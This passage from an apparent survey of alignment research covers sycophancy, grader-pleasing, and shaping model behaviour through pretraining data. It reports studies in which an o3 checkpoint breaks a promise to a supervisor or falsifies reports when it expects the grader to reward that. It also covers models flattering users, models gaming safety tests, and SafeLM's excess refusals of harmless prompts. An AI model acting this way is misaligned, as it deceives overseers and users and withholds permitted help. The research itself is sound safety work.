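Narrower outputs can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found that the option the models rated most likely matched people's choices less often after post-training, which wouldn't have happened if post-training had only made the models more confident. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human habits of thought with correct answers. That fits the result for reasoning tasks, where people rely on rules of thumb and often get things wrong.

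These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much preference judgements contribute. Fine-tuning does not in itself make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on part of the same collection, became better at predicting people in experiments it had not seen, by $d = 0.28$. The data and the goal of the training evidently matter more than whether a model is fine-tuned at all.

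Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, changed predictions by at most 0.02 in either direction for both base and instruction-tuned models.

### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion or praising weak work. Preference training can encourage it because a judgement records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If a model is equally likely to agree with a user or correct them before preference training, and 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, training at $\beta = 0.1$ will make the model agree 88% of the time.

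*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in real preference data. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

How much preference training encourages flattery probably depends on who gives the ratings. InstructGPT's labellers rated answers to other people's requests, so flattery of the person asking had less effect on them than on users rating their own conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

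It is less clear whether base models flatter too. They might, since people who talk to each other online often share opinions, and a model that predicts such text well will continue a stated opinion with agreement. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models tended to repeat a user's views back even before preference training, and that RLHF did not remove this tendency. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size, while some of the post-trained models did. Differences in pretraining data may explain the conflicting results. Preference training can therefore increase flattery, but it isn't always the source.

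### Pleasing the grader

A model can also learn to produce whatever the scoring process rewards, regardless of what users or developers want. This can happen in any reinforcement learning, whether the scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences or a program that runs tests on code. It is hard to detect because aiming for a high score and aiming to do what people want usually lead to the same behaviour.

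In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

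$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader favours } f,\ \text{leadership opposes } f) - R(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{leadership favours } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

The documents had to set two parties' preferences against each other because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified which party a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

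They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader more as training went on, though the rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set users against leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so this training seems to have increased attention to the grader in particular.

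A second experiment concerned honesty instead of punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
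| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any invented documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time. The documents about task completion therefore changed its behaviour little, while those about honesty made it keep the promise. This means that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In a second test, on falsifying reports, which documents the model had read again made little difference for the early checkpoint and a large difference for the late one.

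Such a model could pass safety tests because it recognises what they reward, and further training might only teach it which behaviour to show in which setting. The models were unfinished, though, and had learned about their graders from fabricated text, so the percentages don't predict how the released o3 behaves. The experiment also didn't compare reinforcement learning on human preferences (RLHF) with the same method on checkable tasks. RLHF gives a model a similar incentive to please its grader, but the size of the effect under RLHF is unknown.

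### When a base model is the better choice

A base model is worth considering when the user wants a sample of what people might write or do. The best-supported use is simulating participants in an experiment, though the gain in accuracy is small and may not justify the extra work of writing prompts. Recent Qwen models have the most to gain because they have the widest gap between base and instruction-tuned versions. If suitable human data exists, fine-tuning on it may work even better.

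Base models also suit the early stages of creative work, when a writer wants many different starting points. A post-trained model is the better choice for getting one good story on the first attempt. Variety also matters when generating training data for other models. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on mathematics questions written by post-trained models, questions requested directly lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while those from the best-performing form of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%. They did not test questions written by a base model, so a developer should compare the two sources before switching to a base model, which is less convenient to use.

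In all these uses, somebody selects or checks the outputs before anyone relies on them. West and Potts argue for the value of base models but do not recommend releasing untested ones to the public. A company could use a base model to draft a hundred slogans for its staff to sort through and still need a post-trained model to answer customers.

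## Controlling behaviour through the pretraining data

Developers can also control a base model by changing the text it learns from. They can remove, label or add text while still training the model only to predict the next token. This changes how the base model behaves before post-training begins.

### Filtering, tagging and adding text

*Filtering* removes unwanted text from the pretraining data. The developer decides what counts as unwanted, scores the text with a classifier, and discards whatever scores above a threshold. The model trains on the rest, often more than once to make up for the lost tokens.

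*Tagging*, which researchers call *conditional training*, keeps all the pretraining data. A program scores each sentence and puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learns which kind of sentence follows each marker, so the developer can later ask for good text by starting the prompt with the good marker.

*Adding text* means writing new documents that show the behaviour the developer wants and mixing them into the ordinary text. Another language model usually writes the documents in bulk, and they often make up about 1% of the total.

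Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 sentences are insults and that a classifier catches 90 of them without flagging anything else. Filtering leaves 10 insults in 9,910 sentences, or about 0.1%. Tagging marks the same 9,910 sentences "good", so a model that learned perfectly would insult people equally rarely with either method. But the model trained on tagged data can also learn what an insult is from the 90 that the classifier caught.

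In symbols, asking for good text gives

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

where $x$ is a sentence. If the classifier always gives a sentence the same label, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is either 1 or 0. Flagged sentences therefore get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. In theory, tagging can therefore rule text out completely, unlike a reward with a KL penalty. A real model only approximates the formula, and the insults that the classifier missed remain.

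The good marker works like the "Okay" that made Olmo-3-7B better at mathematics, except that developers create the link on purpose.

### Conditional training on small models

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared these methods on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They tried to reduce offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's style guide. Automatic programs scored the text, so the "human preferences" in the title enter only indirectly.

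When the models wrote 4,096 texts without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the test would miss offensive language that the classifier can't recognise. Conditional training did about as well as ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding, but not on programming. Filtering also greatly reduced unwanted text, and did best on code style. But on personal information and code, filtering moved the models' predictions further from those of a much stronger model, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability.

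The improvement partly persisted under hostile prompts. InstructGPT generated prompts meant to draw out bad text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. Models with conditional training resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models, but their scores worsened with each round and did not level off.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the feedback has to come during pretraining. They took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and added the tags only to the remaining text. Models trained with tags throughout produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. After one round of hostile prompts, the late-tagged models leaked as much as the fully tagged model did after ten rounds.

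This is evidence that more feedback works better, but it doesn't show that giving feedback earlier helps, because the fully tagged model also saw two to ten times as many tags. It also isn't a comparison with RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left out the results because it did worse than their supervised methods. Their late training used a far larger share of the total tokens than fine-tuning normally does, which makes the remaining gap more striking.

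### Rewriting harmful text

Filtering out all harmful text can backfire. *Safety Pretraining* describes how the developers of SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text with an explanation of the harm. For example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The developers turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which one speaker declines a request, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

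They gave each version of the model the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples. After this tuning, attacks almost never succeeded. Then they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and attacked them again.

| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
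| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics as well | 20.0% |
| With tags on harmful text as well | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. SafeLM's developers think it never learned how to respond to harmful material, which fits tagging's theoretical advantage over filtering. But a five-point difference between two training runs is modest evidence, and the safest subset also differs from the full web in topics and style.

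The developers marked harmful passages by scattering tags through about 5% of the positions in each one. When the model generates text, a program can look one token ahead and discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. When the developers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, the success rate was about 30% after the mathematics training, so the tags had to be in the pretraining data for the protection to last.

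SafeLM's developers found no increase in needless refusals on 300 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) later reported that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while the researchers' own models of similar size refused 14% to 17%. When the researchers trained SafeLM's base model on their own post-training data, it refused only 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore seems to come from its post-training.

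### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as villains or as subjects of safety research on deception. A model that learns to predict what "an AI" does next might act out those descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each.

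The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read articles, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety and write 4,174 test questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and transcripts, other models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The documents formed two sets, with the AI behaving well in one and badly in the other. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations the documents cover.

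One model trained on ordinary data. Another trained on data from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI, taking out over 9% of the pretraining documents. The remaining two trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which were good for one model and bad for the other. All four then had the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last two columns use the questions that had matching documents, and the final column adds a system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

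| Pretraining data | Base: matching documents | Base: no matching documents | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, with the good-conduct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. Most of the effect remained after post-training. With the good-conduct prompt, the model with good examples and the ordinary model still differed by 25 points after identical SFT and DPO. Combining the good examples with filtering helped only slightly more than adding good examples alone.

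Post-training made the best model slightly worse when it had no system prompt, raising its misalignment rate from 9% to 13%. This is hard to square with a simple account in which models act out what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety data in post-training covered misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous instructions, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

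The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary model, choosing the bad action 21% of the time compared with 34%. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour clearly, which made that behaviour easier for post-training to suppress. But when the researchers added the bad examples only late, either during midtraining or in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, the finished models chose the bad action 42% to 43% of the time with the same prompt, worse than the ordinary model. Nobody has a good explanation for why bad examples should help early in training but harm later. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could also account for part of the difference.

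Timing had a different effect on the good examples:

| When the good examples were added | Base model | After SFT and DPO, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Final billion tokens only | 1% | 15% |

Examples added late in pretraining changed the base model most, but they also lost more of their effect in post-training. Even so, adding synthetic text only to the final billion tokens, where it made up half the data, worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as much synthetic text over the whole run. A developer who already has a base model could therefore get most of the benefit with little further training.

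Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were present throughout training. Adding public-domain stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to feature a kind AI companion improved the answers much less than the targeted documents did, perhaps because most of a story's words are about other things.

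### What two-option questions can measure

Random choice would produce the bad action half the time. The ordinary base model chose it 45% of the time, so it may have had little leaning either way. The drop to 9% shows a strong preference for the good action, but the starting rate is too close to chance to call the ordinary model misaligned.

The good answer is also easy to spot, so a model can do well by recognising which answer is expected. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when asked to be a good assistant and 99% of the time when asked to play a misaligned AI. Each question describes a situation in a few sentences, and the model answers with a letter. The questions do not test whether a model would behave well over hours of work with real tools, which Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak to attempt.

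The textbook questions are a useful check, but they closely resemble the other questions because the same model wrote them in the same format about similar risks. The added documents had little effect on personality test scores apart from lowering some antisocial traits, and post-training removed most of the differences.

Ordinary training can also reach low rates, so developers may have other ways to get the same answers. With the good-conduct prompt, the finished OLMo 2 7B, trained without these documents added to its data, chose the bad action 7.7% of the time, slightly less often than the best model in the main experiment. But OLMo 2 is a more capable model with different post-training, so this result can't replace the matched comparison.

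### A persona from the first token

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe a good AI from outside. Minder and colleagues instead added comments in the future assistant's own voice to the pretraining data. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the values the assistant should hold, and picked about 10% of the training documents, half harmful and half harmless by volume. A language model then inserted a comment, 53 tokens long on average, at a random point in each document. The comment judges the preceding text in the first person by the standards of the constitution, and a marker before it shows that the assistant is speaking. After pretraining, SFT taught the model to answer users in the same voice.

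The experiment separates the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, which the conditional-training study could not do. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens. Another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining, with its earlier training unchanged. The total text contributing to the loss was identical for both models, as was the SFT.

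Early comments affected moral choices. On dilemmas that training had not covered, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model and 18 points less often than a model without comments. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two put learning and creativity first. Midtraining was enough for resisting jailbreaks and worked slightly better than early comments.

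The advantage over the midtraining model was only about 4 points in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The increase with size is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than those of current commercial models.

The early values also needed post-training to bring them out. When the researchers used the same SFT requests with ordinary answers instead of answers in the persona's voice, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the necessary connection *persona binding*. To test it, they removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Drawing on its pretraining, the early model still cited that article 21% as often as it would have with the examples, while a model without the comments never did.

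The researchers scored the dilemmas by the probability of each option, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. They tested neither preference training nor reinforcement learning after SFT, so it is unknown whether the connection holds after either one.

### The last text before post-training

Two models can look the same after SFT and still respond differently to preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports an experiment with a version of OLMo 2 1B that had seen 49 billion tokens. The researchers made six copies and continued each copy's pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, then gave all six the same SFT and DPO. They measured

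$$\text{erosion} = (\text{refusal rate after SFT}) - (\text{refusal rate after DPO})$$

on harmful requests. After SFT, the copy that had last read ordinary web text and the copy that had last read safety text refused about equally often. The safety text consisted mostly of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. DPO, which used general preferences about helpfulness, then lowered both refusal rates, but by different amounts.

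| Harmful requests | Erosion, web text last (points) | Erosion, safety text last (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Text about how AI systems ought to behave gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, so copying refusal phrases can't explain the safety text's protection. The order of training also mattered. Erosion on AdvBench was 2.6 points when a copy was trained on filtered web text and then safety text, and 12.7 points when the order was reversed.

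The difference also appeared with reinforcement learning on a checkable task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text. Neither task rewarded or punished refusals, so the loss was a side effect.

The protection shrank as the amount of earlier training grew. The same 500 million tokens reduced erosion by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of training, by 3.0 after 504 billion and by about 0.5 after 4 trillion. If the effect depends on the proportion of safety text to earlier training, a developer would need billions of tokens of safety text to get a clear effect on a model trained as long as current ones.

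The surviving effect was a general tendency to refuse. The copy trained with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers would gain less from adding safety text than the refusal rates suggest.

The timing results in this study and the persona study are more consistent than they first appear. In both, late text affected refusals most, while the persona study found an advantage for early text on moral choices. It is not yet known whether this split holds for larger models.

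### Do models drift back to pretrained behaviour?

One argument for controlling pretraining is that later training never quite takes. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, claim that post-trained models are *elastic*: further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end, with

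$$F \propto |D_i|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, which corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is how far the model moves from that dataset's distribution, which corresponds to the stretch. $F$ is the same for every dataset, so if the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the SFT data, a disturbance should move the model 1,000 times as far from the SFT distribution as from the pretraining distribution.

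The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together. In practice, post-training comes last, with its own learning rate and often several passes over the data, so a dataset's size does not reliably indicate how much it influences the model.

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at successive points during SFT and trained earlier and later versions on each other's outputs. Moving a later version back towards an earlier one always gave a lower loss than moving forwards. For Llama-2-7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 moving back and 0.202 moving forwards. But the two directions used different target texts, and the earlier version's outputs may have been easier to predict.

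In the second, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The scores of models trained on more safe or positive examples fell faster and ended lower. Scores also fell faster at first for larger models and for those with more pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that models quickly returned to the baseline under reversed fine-tuning, however long the first round had lasted.

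Training on unsafe answers would make almost any model less safe, so these tests can't easily show whether a model is reverting to its pretrained behaviour or just learning from the new data. A model that starts higher also has further to fall, and it makes larger errors on the opposite examples, which produce larger updates. This could explain the faster fall, but not why the models with more positive training ended up below the others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also proposes that models revert towards their pretrained behaviour, and it attributes most of the reversion to examples whose targets differ most from the model's predictions.

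A better test uses new data unrelated to the behaviour in question. Tice and colleagues, who had cited elasticity as a reason for their work, fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models stayed near their post-trained rates rather than returning to their base rates. This was a gentle test, however, because the data came from datasets already used to train them.

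Other results are mixed. The mathematics training nearly quadrupled the success rate of attacks on SafeLM's ordinary counterpart but barely affected SafeLM, as one would expect if models drift back to what they learned first. After Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on the moral dilemmas, but the models with early comments kept their lead. The success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

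So harmless fine-tuning can undo refusals, which fits the earlier finding that refusals often depend on an answer's first few words. The evidence that models generally tend to return to their pretrained behaviour is much weaker. Better pretraining also doesn't protect against all harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the good examples in pretraining made no consistent difference.

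### Where the preferences enter

All these models learned through next-token prediction, mostly with the standard loss, but somebody's judgement of good and bad shaped each of them. Whether this training still counts as unsupervised depends on whether the term refers to the loss or to the data.

Tagging does not count as pretraining under the strict definition, because the tag is a label marking which text is good. Filtering is a less clear case, because a classifier selects the text the model is trained on but adds no label to it. If this selection counts as supervision, hardly any pretraining is unsupervised, since laboratories routinely discard most of the text they collect. Refusal dialogues added to the pretraining data are very similar to SFT examples, and calling them pretraining describes when the model is trained on them more than what it learns from them.

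Filtering pretraining data can require few labelled examples. SafeLM's developers trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. Preference training can also affect the data indirectly. Finished assistants such as GPT-5 Mini wrote many of the documents about well-behaved AI, so their post-training influenced the new model's pretraining data. These experiments therefore can't show that a model learns good conduct without any influence from preference training.

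These results weaken the claim by Rafailov and colleagues that control is difficult because pretraining is completely unsupervised. Control is difficult when developers use web text as they find it, but much of the difficulty comes from the data, which developers can change while keeping the same kind of training. However, the improvements came from adding judgements of what is wanted, so the results also support the reasoning behind the claim, while showing that those judgements can be added during pretraining.

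Unlike data selection, preference training can respond to what a particular model writes. If raters notice that a model has started to flatter users, they can mark those answers down in the next round. A developer who chooses pretraining text has to anticipate the fault, then wait for the run to finish to see whether the choice worked. Each full run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Changing the intended behaviour later through the data requires another run or a round of continued pretraining. Pretraining text is therefore better suited to values that a developer expects to keep than to details of tone and format that may change with the next product.
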